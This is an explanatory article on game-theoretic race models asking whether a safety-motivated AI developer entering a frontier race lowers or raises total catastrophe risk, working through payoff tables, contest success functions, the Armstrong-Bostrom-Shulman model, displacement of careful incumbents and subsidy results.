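# Game-theoretic models of safety-motivated entry into frontier AI races

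## The question and the parts of a race model

Safety-motivated entry is the founding or funding of a frontier AI developer by people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. A frontier developer is a company or government project working on the most capable AI systems of its day, and the feared catastrophes range from loss of human control over such a system to human extinction. These people usually argue that less careful developers will build powerful AI whether or not anyone joins them, so it is better to have a careful developer at the front. A careful developer brings caution to the race, but it also adds a competitor. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers a way to test the argument for entry.

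*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Sam Altman made a similar case to Elon Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, with Google as the developer to beat. But Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also warns against "a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". The same essay gives another reason to work at the frontier, that some safety research is only possible on the largest models. The simplest race models leave out this benefit, which does not depend on winning the race.

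Entry means that a new developer joins the race to build the most capable AI. The effect of entry is always measured against the same race without the entrant. The developers already racing are the incumbents. A careful entrant accepts less risk of catastrophe for a given gain than the incumbents do, and enters for this reason. Total risk is the chance that anyone in the race causes a catastrophe, so even the safest developer in the field could raise it by entering, if its arrival made the others hurry.

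### Players, choices and payoffs

A race model has a set of players, which may be companies or states, who each choose how to trade speed against safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, lets each team pick a safety level between 0 and 1. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the resource is compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, which each lab divides among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Gan holds the safety share at 5% and lets labs choose only how much goes into capability research. The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) choose only when to stop advancing.

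These differences affect what "careful" can mean. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can't make a given level of technology safer, so a careful firm can only stop earlier. If firms instead divide a budget between speed and safety, a careful firm can move money from speed to safety.

Every model needs a prize for being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) treats the race as winner-takes-all, with a payoff of about zero for coming second. In Gan's model, each surviving lab keeps a business of some value, and the winner receives an extra prize. That prize makes up half of the industry's value in the main calibration.

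Players compete for a prize but risk a loss that they all share. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), every player loses the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well take part and hope to win. Because the loss is shared, each player also counts only its own part of the damage. Tan puts the full loss from ruin in a two-player race at twice what either player takes into account.

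In an invented example that combines these parts, two labs each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 points, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0, and each lab loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. A fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time, and labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if only one is fast, and 18% if both are fast.

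| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Points for a careful lab | Points for a fast lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 47 | – |
| One careful, one fast | 10% | 8 | 62 |
| Both fast | 18% | – | 23 |

For instance, a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong times an 80% chance of winning 100 points gives 72, and subtracting 10 for the 10% risk of losing 100 points gives 62.

Going fast raises a lab's score from 47 to 62 if the other lab is careful, and from 8 to 23 if the other lab is fast. Both labs therefore go fast. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and here both labs would prefer the careful outcome, with 47 points each and a ninth of the risk, but neither can bring it about alone.

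Heads of AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish two situations that could explain such answers. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does, as in the table. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The firms then face a coordination problem, in which trust and the ability to see what the other is doing matter much more.

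### How speed turns into a chance of winning

The 80% in the example came from nowhere. A full model derives it from a contest success function, which is a formula that takes the effort or strength of every contestant and returns each one's probability of winning. The commonest is the Tullock form, which gives player *i* the probability

p_i = x_i^a / (x_1^a + x_2^a + … + x_n^a)

where x_i is the player's strength and *a* is a positive number. In Polborn's version strength comes from loosening the restrictions on one's own AI, so a player buys a better chance of winning with a higher risk of catastrophe.

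The exponent *a* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in speed or capability raises the chance of winning. A lab twice as strong as its only rival wins about half the time when *a* is close to 0, 67% of the time when *a* is 1, 80% when *a* is 2 (the figure in the example) and 97% when *a* is 5. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), a study of conflict over resources, calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding".

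A new entrant adds a term to the formula's denominator, which lowers every existing contestant's probability of winning, whether or not that contestant is careful. Only relative strength matters, so if all the contestants double their strength, their chances stay the same. If they gain strength by cutting safety, they could all end up in more danger with the same odds as before.

Gan uses a different formula, the logit, in which the chances of winning depend on how many months apart the labs arrive. At the decisiveness Gan uses, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. Gan assumed that labs put half their compute into capability research and picked the decisiveness at which the model's labs choose to do so, rather than measuring it in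 the AI industry.

### Hazard

A model can treat catastrophe as a one-time risk when somebody finishes, as Armstrong and colleagues do, or as a risk that lasts as long as development continues. The second approach needs a hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month for a year. The chance of getting through one month is 99% and the chance of getting through all twelve is about 89%, so the chance of a catastrophe during the year is about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe in June can only happen if there was none from January to May.

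When a model includes a hazard, slowing the race has two opposing effects. It adds months of exposure to danger, but it also gives safety research more time, which could lower the danger in each month. Which effect is larger depends on where the hazard comes from, and the models differ on this. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when the last firm stops. Gan assumes that danger comes both from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows and from using a model that already exists. In Gan's model, a pause removes the first danger but not the second, which shrinks only as safety knowledge grows.

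### How one player's choice moves the others

An entrant's effect on risk depends partly on how the incumbents respond. Economists classify such responses by their direction. Choices are strategic complements when more of something from one player makes more of it the best response for the others. For example, when one petrol station cuts its price, the station across the road does best to cut its price too. Choices are strategic substitutes when more from one player makes less the best response for the others. For example, the more one flatmate cleans a shared kitchen, the less reason the other has to clean it.

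Speed in an AI race could be a strategic complement or a strategic substitute. If it is a complement, one developer's acceleration leads the others to speed up, and one developer's restraint would lead them to slow down. If it is a substitute, rivals slow down when a developer pulls ahead and speed up when one holds back, which would offset part of a careful developer's slowdown. Gan's model allows both reactions, depending on the size of the prize.

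### Putting a careful developer into the model

The two labs in the example want the same things, but a careful entrant by definition wants something different. Players have heterogeneous safety preferences when they differ in how much risk of catastrophe they will accept for a given gain. Polborn measures this difference by assigning each player a number equal to the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, where surviving without winning counts as zero. A player whose number is 0.1 will accept at most one percentage point of catastrophe risk for every ten percentage points of added chance of winning, when the alternative is to survive and certainly lose.

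Polborn illustrates the scale with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who learned in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. Compton first thought Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending mankind, which corresponds to a value of zero. He was later willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

Both labs in the example have a value of 1. If one of them instead counts a catastrophe as a loss of 300 points, three times the gain from winning, its value becomes one third. Against a fast rival, it scores −12 by being careful and −13 by going fast. Against a careful rival, it scores 43 by being careful and 42 by going fast. It is therefore careful in both cases, though the difference is small. The other lab still goes fast, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 18% to 10%. If the first lab had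 put the loss at 250 points, it would have gone fast too, so a lab that cares more about safety than its competitors may still behave as they do.

This is roughly the picture behind the case for careful entry. But the example replaced a reckless lab with a careful one, while entry adds a third lab and leaves both reckless labs in the race.

Many race models have to be altered before they can represent a careful entrant, because their players are identical. Fudenberg and Koh write that they "impose symmetry across firms". Gan's labs share the same technology and the same stakes, and Tan models two identical players, leaving more players and unequal losses from ruin to later work. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which is how much a team loses when a rival builds a safe system first, and mention differing enmities only as a possible refinement. Assuming identical players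 makes the equilibrium much easier to find, but it also makes any new player a copy of the incumbents. To study a careful entrant, a modeler has to give one player a greater fear of catastrophe or a weaker wish to win, or fix its safety effort in advance. Polborn's players can differ in how much they value winning, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a cautious public developer that joins a private race.

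Once the careful developer is in the model, it can change total risk through several channels:

- It changes who is likely to build the decisive system, the one that wins the race. The resulting change in risk is the winner-identity effect.
- It may bring the whole field to that system sooner, or with less safety work done, which is the aggregate-speed effect.
- It adds a project whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe, if a project can do so without winning.
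- Incumbents may speed up or slow down in response.
- It may alter the lead, the distance between the front-runner and the next developer, and with it the time a leader can afford to spend on safety.
- Its caution may weaken as the race tightens.
- Its founders may be wrong about how careful they are compared with everyone else.
- The race they set out to make safer might have started later without them, or not at all.

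## How more competitors reduce safety in the first formal model

An entrant could reduce the safety work done in a race even if it were no different from the existing teams. Armstrong and colleagues derived this effect in a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI and calculated how much safety each team gives up as the number of teams grows.

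### The set-up

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology with its talent and money if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

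Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.7, and its rival has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.2 and 0.3, so the less capable team wins, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the more capable team had won, the risk would have been 30%.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that goes from complete safety to none always gains one point. That point equals the whole gap in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 1, but only a quarter of the gap when μ is 4, so cutting corners then does much less to make up for low capability.

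A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A rival's safe win is therefore 40% as bad as a disaster when *e* is 0.4, and equally bad when *e* is 1.

Even at an enmity of 1, teams still take some precautions, because winning with s = 0 means certain disaster and a payoff of zero. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that in such models generally, competition often leads to less safety than one would want, without removing it altogether.

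### When no team knows its own strength

In the simplest version, teams choose their safety levels before they know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level in equilibrium, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

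To find that level, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay where they are.

The cut helps if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Wherever that rival stands, the team's own capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of finishing that close behind is ε/μ. Overtaking the rival raises the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, an improvement of es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ.

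If a team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, cutting safety raises the chance of disaster by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. Otherwise the risk is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50%. If both were at 0.8 instead, cutting safety by 0.01 would bring either team an expected gain of 0.008 and an expected loss of 0.005, so both would cut. At 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so neither team cuts further. If a third team joins, the loss from another cut of 0.01 falls to 0.0033 while the gain stays at 0.005. All three teams therefore cut their safety levels to one third, and the risk rises to 67%.

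Adding competitors reduces a team's expected loss from cutting corners, because its own precautions matter only if it wins, and each team wins less often in a larger field. The gain from cutting corners stays the same, since the chance of overtaking the best rival is ε/μ however many rivals there are.

The first few entrants therefore add most of the risk. In this example, a third team adds 17 percentage points, a fourth adds 8 and a fifth adds 5. Someone who joins a crowded race could fairly tell critics that the other teams had already given up most of their safety. But a third team can also add much more than 17 points. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33%.

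Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so a fall in one can offset a rise in the other. Three teams with an enmity of two thirds would be exactly as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. Bova and colleagues studied one way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Losing matters less if the winner has to spend part of the prize on causes that the losers also value. By their formula, pledging one third of the prize would cancel the effect of adding a third team in this example, if every team valued the donations as much as its own winnings. If they valued the donations only 60% as much, the pledge would have to be about 45%.

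Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk, but for a different reason. In their model, total resources are fixed, and fragmentation shifts some of them from safety to speed.

### When each team knows only its own strength

The result is less clear when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses

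s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

or complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Stronger teams are safer. A weak team will probably lose, so it gives up little by dropping its precautions. A strong team will probably win anyway, and a cut would mostly add risk to victories it was going to have. With two teams and an enmity of 1, for instance, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. Even after paying for its extra safety the stronger team has the higher score, so the strongest team always wins.

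The race is more dangerous when each team privately knows its own capability. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three, compared with 50% and 67% when no team knows any team's capability. The difference is much larger at an enmity of 0.5, where the risk with two teams rises from zero to 56% once each learns its own capability.

An additional team now has two opposite effects on safety. The denominator en − e + 1 grows, so a team of any given capability takes fewer precautions unless it is strong enough to be completely safe. But the winner is the strongest of a larger group, and stronger teams are safer. The winner's average capability is two thirds of μ with two teams, three quarters with three, and five sixths with five.

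The total risk follows from averaging 1 − s(x) over the possible winners. If we write D for en − e + 1, the risk is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)D) when μ is less than D

D^n/((n + 1)μ^n) when μ is D or more

At an enmity of 0.5, D is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The formulas then give these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk at μ = 2 | Risk at μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 3.1% |
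| 4 | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 56.3% | 12.5% |

Every additional team raises the risk when μ is 2, but when μ is 4, a race with five teams is slightly safer than a race with two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks when information is private, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

With μ = 4, the overall risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. A team cuts corners only if its capability is below a threshold, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The chance that every team is below the threshold is 14% with two teams and 24% with five, so the winner is more likely to have cut corners when there are five. But the best of five teams usually isn't far below the threshold, so it usually hasn't cut safety by much. The average risk from a corner-cutting winner is 17% with five teams, compared with 33% with two.

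Armstrong and colleagues plotted two teams against five, but entry usually means adding one team. At an enmity of 0.5, a third team lowers the risk once μ is above about 2.7, where the risk with two teams is about 11%. At an enmity of 1, μ has to be above about 5, where the risk with two teams is about 5%. A third team therefore helps in races where cutting corners gains little and the danger is already fairly low. Even in such a race, with μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, a fourth team makes almost no difference and each later one raises the risk.

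Adding a team can also reduce risk when capability matters little. Armstrong and colleagues write that more teams will "certainly worsen the situation" in this case, but under their own formula this is not true when enmity is below one seventh. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.1, the risk falls from 39.4% with two teams to 37.5% with three. Teams that hardly mind losing reduce their safety only slightly when a rival joins, and having a stronger winner lowers the risk by more than this raises it.

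Neither exception fits the usual argument for careful entry well. The new team lowers the risk because it may turn out to be the strongest, and it has the same chance of this as each incumbent. A newcomer that started far behind would have a much smaller chance. The teams must also not know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead, and additional teams raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues note that splitting a team in two could help only if the halves somehow forgot each other's capabilities. A developer founded by people who had just left an incumbent would have the same problem. In general, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

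### Assumptions that matter for entry

Armstrong and colleagues compare races with different numbers of teams, but the teams don't choose whether to join. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model but also take entry as given. They suggest that later work let states choose how much to spend, since some may do best by staying out.

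The payoffs in the original model give a rough idea of when an outsider would choose to enter. Suppose two teams are racing with μ = 1, no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, and an outsider with the same preferences can join at no cost. At an enmity of 1, the outsider gets nothing by staying out, even if the race ends safely, and an expected 0.11 by joining. It therefore joins, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. At an enmity of 0.5, it stays out, because it gets 0.5 if it leaves the race to the two incumbents, who are completely safe, and an expected 0.44 if it joins. In these examples, the outsider enters when it considers another team's win as bad as a disaster, which is nearly the opposite of the motive that safety-minded founders usually give.

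The model does not include time, so it cannot represent powerful AI arriving sooner or later. Fudenberg and Koh call it a static race for this reason. If an entrant made the technology arrive five years earlier but every team kept the same precautions, the calculated risk would not change. The model therefore covers only one part of the aggregate-speed effect, the loss of safety work.

In the model, a team that loses the race can't cause a disaster through its own mistakes. Its entry can still make the race more dangerous, because the other teams reduce their precautions in response.

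Another strong assumption is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a formula in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. The original model is the limiting case in which the race is infinitely decisive. They solve their version for two states and find that, when capabilities are unknown or private, less decisive races are safer because a cut in safety is less likely to change the winner. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much narrower, and the United States began to spend far more on speed. The example fits the model, but a single wartime case is weak evidence for it, because the war was also becoming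 more urgent.

In the score c − s, each unit of added safety lowers performance by the same amount. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that real AI development works like this. Customers might reward careful companies, and if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, safety could improve performance. Where that is true, a new competitor gives the others less reason to cut safety, and might even give them a reason to increase it. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to match reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. Armstrong and colleagues were also cautious, and in the abstract of the 2016 version they recommend using the results only if they "persist in more realistic models".

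All the teams in the model want the same things, so a new team is no more careful than the others. When information is private, safety does depend on which team wins, but the winner is safer because it is more capable, not because it cares more about safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, and expect democracies to fear one more than autocracies do. In their model, the race becomes safer as the states' average fear of disaster rises, which gives some support to the idea that a careful competitor helps. But a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. The model has only two states, so the careful state replaces a less careful one instead of joining as a third.

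## How a careful entrant changes who wins

The argument for careful entry is strongest if only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. The danger then depends on who builds the decisive system, and a careful entrant takes some of the incumbents' chance of building it. The entrant can lower the total risk even if it is not perfectly safe or the most likely winner.

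Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. Race models can be used to test this claim. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argues that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway.

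### An accounting formula for total risk

If only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the total risk is a sum over all the developers in the race:

total risk = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_n r_n

where p_i is a developer's chance of winning and r_i is the risk of catastrophe if it wins. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same sum for one version of their model, though they add up the chances of a safe outcome instead of a catastrophe.

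Before entry, the sum is simply the incumbents' average risk, with likelier winners counting for more. Call this average r. The entrant has a chance q of winning and a risk r_E if it does. Entry may also change the incumbents' average risk, and Δ is the size of that rise. Total risk after entry is then

q r_E + (1 − q)(r + Δ)

This is lower than r if

q(r − r_E) > (1 − q)Δ

The left side is the benefit from races the entrant wins, and the right side is the damage in races an incumbent still wins.

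As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are two incumbents with equal chances of winning, one with a risk of 30% and the other with a risk of 20%. The total risk is 25%. A careful entrant with a risk of 10% then joins and wins one time in three. If the incumbents don't change, the total risk falls to 20%. If entry makes them less careful, the benefit shrinks, and it is gone once their average risk has risen by 7.5 percentage points, to 32.5%. What determines Δ is a separate question, but the formula gives the largest Δ at which entry still does no harm:

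Δ = (r − r_E) × q/(1 − q)

This limit falls quickly as the entrant's chance of winning falls. With the same risks but a 10% chance of winning, the entrant does harm if it raises the incumbents' average risk by more than 1.7 points. With a 5% chance, the limit is 0.8 points. Being safer raises the limit only slightly for an entrant that is unlikely to win. An entrant with no risk and a 10% chance of winning has a limit of 2.8 points, well below the 7.5 points for the less safe entrant that wins a third of the time.

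Under the formula, an entrant can lower the total risk even if it is riskier than the safer incumbent. For example, if the incumbents don't change, an entrant with a risk of 22% lowers the total from 25% to 24%, because it is safer than the average developer whose place it takes.

### Whom the entrant displaces

The last result depends on the entrant reducing both incumbents' chances of winning equally. Δ is a change in an average, so it can be positive even if neither incumbent changes its precautions, as long as entry reduces the careful incumbent's chances more than the reckless one's.

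The common contest formulas assume that a new entrant reduces careful and reckless incumbents' chances of winning in the same proportion, as long as the incumbents' own strengths stay the same. Yu (2025) states the underlying property, known as Luce's choice axiom, in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*. Under this axiom, each incumbent's new chance of winning is its old chance multiplied by the chance that the entrant loses. If the entrant wins one time in three, two incumbents at 50% both fall to 33%. Yu proves that when there are at least three contestants and more effort always helps, the axiom holds only if each contestant's chance is its own strength divided by everybody's combined strength. The Tullock and logit formulas both have this form, so anyone who uses them assumes equal proportional losses, perhaps without meaning to.

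Economists illustrate the axiom's weakness with an example about buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the town adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom predicts that a third of commuters will use each option, but most drivers would keep driving, and the two buses would share the other half. Similarly, a careful AI developer may draw mostly from the most careful incumbent if it appeals to the same engineers, investors and customers.

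Suppose the entrant in the illustration takes its whole one-third chance of winning from the incumbent with a 20% risk. The reckless incumbent still wins half the time, so the total risk falls from 25% to only 21.7%, rather than to 20%. It falls because the entrant is safer than the developer it displaced. But if the entrant's risk is 22%, the total rises to 25.7%. An entrant that is safer than the average incumbent can therefore increase the total risk if it mostly displaces a developer that is safer still.

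Recruitment can do more damage, because it may help the reckless incumbent directly. Imagine that half of the careful incumbent's staff leave to found the entrant and take half of its strength with them. The reckless incumbent is now twice as strong as either of its rivals. How much this matters depends on decisiveness, the exponent *a* in the Tullock formula:

| Decisiveness | Reckless incumbent wins | Careful incumbent wins | Entrant wins | Total risk |
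|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 17% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 27.0% |

The entrant has half the risk of the team it left, and no team has become less careful. Yet at a decisiveness of 3, the split raises total risk by 2 points, because two half-sized careful teams are together less likely to beat the reckless team than the single team was.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company has since hired from several rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost eleven to one. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki data reported by Fortune (2026).

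It is hard to judge displacement from these figures. DeepMind was still hiring about two such people for every one who left, so it was still growing, but more slowly. Some of those who chose Anthropic might have gone to Meta if Anthropic hadn't existed, in which case DeepMind would have lost them anyway. The sign of the effect also depends on how careful each of these companies is, which hiring data can't show.

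If safety staff leave an incumbent for the entrant, the incumbent may become more dangerous as well as weaker, which would raise Δ again. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic has absorbed too much AI safety talent, and that some of these people might do more good elsewhere. Carlsmith's test is to imagine today's industry without Anthropic. Carlsmith feels worse about that world, but adds that one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing in it.

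### What caution costs in chances of winning

So far q and r_E have been set independently. In most race models they are connected, because making a developer safer also makes it slower or weaker.

The score model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest value of capability minus safety wins, makes this cost very large. Take two incumbents with a safety level of 0.5 and an entrant with complete safety, and let all three draw their capability from the same range of 0 to 1. The entrant gives up half a point more than its rivals. If its capability is c, it beats a given rival only when that rival's capability is below c − 0.5. It therefore has no chance if c is below 0.5, and above that its chance of beating both rivals is (c − 0.5)². Averaging over all the values that c could take gives its overall chance of winning:

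∫ (c − 0.5)² dc from 0.5 to 1 = 0.5³/3 = 1/24, or about 4.2%

An entrant that was no safer than the incumbents would win a third of the time. The completely safe entrant almost never wins, so it lowers the total risk only from 50% to 47.9%, even if the incumbents don't change their own safety. At an enmity of 1, their best response is to lower their safety to about 0.48, which brings the total risk back up to 49.9%.

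The entrant can make up for its caution by being more capable. To win a third of the time with complete safety, it would need to draw its capability from a range of 0.5 to 1.5, compared with 0 to 1 for the incumbents. With that advantage, it would lower the total risk to 33% if the incumbents did not respond. Founders who plan to be much safer than everyone else therefore also need a reason to think they will be much better at building AI.

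Caution hurts a lab's chance of winning less when small differences don't decide the race. Suppose precautions make the entrant in the first illustration arrive a year after its two level rivals. At the decisiveness that Gan uses, its chance of winning falls from 33% to 17%, and the benefit of entry falls from 5 points to 2.5. A rise of about 3 points in the incumbents' average risk would then cancel the benefit, compared with 7.5 points without the delay. In a race twice as decisive, the same delay would leave the entrant with a chance of about 8%.

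Commercial and political pressure can add to a careful lab's disadvantage. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that more careful labs run longer series of tests before they release a model or rely on it themselves. It also cites Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using the company's products, as a financial risk of greater caution. But the post finds that the top labs have similar capabilities despite their differences over safety. If so, caution has put labs at much less of a disadvantage in practice than in the score model, at least so far.

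#### How careful should the entrant be?

A developer that only wants to lower the total risk has to balance its safety against its chance of winning. In the score model, with both incumbents fixed at 0.5 and no capability advantage for the entrant, the results are as follows:

| Entrant's safety level | Entrant's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 24.3% | 47.6% |
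| 0.75 | 14.1% | 46.5% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | 47.1% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 47.9% |

The entrant reduces total risk the most when its safety level is 0.75, halfway between its rivals' level and complete safety. The reduction is only 3.5 percentage points, and the entrant accepts a 25% risk of causing the catastrophe itself if it wins.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post based partly on work with Nuño Sempere, gives a more general rule for two developers whose chances of winning change smoothly with their effort. A developer gains by moving resources from safety to capability if the percentage fall in its chance of a safe result, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value it expects to lose if the rival wins. For a developer that cares only about safety, that share depends on how much less safe the rival is. If the rival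 is more careful, the developer loses nothing when the rival wins, so it should move resources from capability to safety.

The rule can favour cutting corners on safety when the rival is reckless. The post considers a developer whose chance of winning rises linearly to 50% as its safety falls to the rival's level. After a reader found a mistake in the original solution, the corrected answer is that a developer that cares only about safety, and has less than a 25% chance of winning, should give up some safety until its chance reaches 25%. So a careful developer could have a sincere reason to become less careful, but a company that only wanted to win could use the same reasoning as an excuse.

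A subsidy can improve the entrant's chances without cutting safety. Jensen and colleagues model two developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. An outsider can offer either of them a discount, set at half price in their examples. The careful developer knows how hard safety is, while its rival underestimates the difficulty. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is sufficiently overconfident, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising the rival. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful often makes the outcome less safe.

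The results are even less favourable when "careful" means that a developer expects to lose more in a disaster. Subsidising the less careful developer was then the better choice under many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried. Helping the careful developer pushes its rival to cut corners, which the careful one may not be able to make up for. A subsidy to the rival instead relieves some of the pressure on the developer most likely to cut corners. A very large subsidy avoids the problem, since a developer with a big enough advantage can win and still spend heavily on safety.

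These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are patterns rather than theorems. The model also has no entry or exit, so the findings apply most directly to a funder choosing which existing developer to support. They are still a warning to anyone who plans to found a developer slightly more careful than the rest. Jensen and colleagues add that the warning doesn't cover a developer that cares only about safety, since both developers in their model also want to win.

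### Helping without winning

Supporters of careful entry can reply that the entrant doesn't have to win. Amodei calls Anthropic's approach a "Race to the Top" and denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The company is meant to make the whole industry safer by publishing safety methods that others can adopt, showing that responsible practices are possible, and giving the public detailed analyses of the risks.

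Most of this help enters the formula through Δ. If the entrant makes the incumbents safer, Δ is negative, and entry lowers the total risk even when q is zero. In the first illustration, an entrant that never won but brought the incumbents' average risk down from 25% to 20% would reduce the total risk as much as one that won a third of the time with a risk of 10%.

Published safety research lowers Δ if incumbents use it, and it lowers r_E if the entrant uses it too. But developers may respond to safer technology by going faster. In Gan's main scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace. But the labs raise the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit. The title of *Technical AI safety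 research plausibly increases p doom* makes the stronger claim that such research may do net harm. Gan's results don't show net harm, since most of the benefit remains.

Setting an example also works through Δ. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is an interested party's account, which gives no figures. Displacement also complicates it, because the same recruits strengthen the entrant (a higher q) and may take safety expertise away from the incumbents (a higher Δ).

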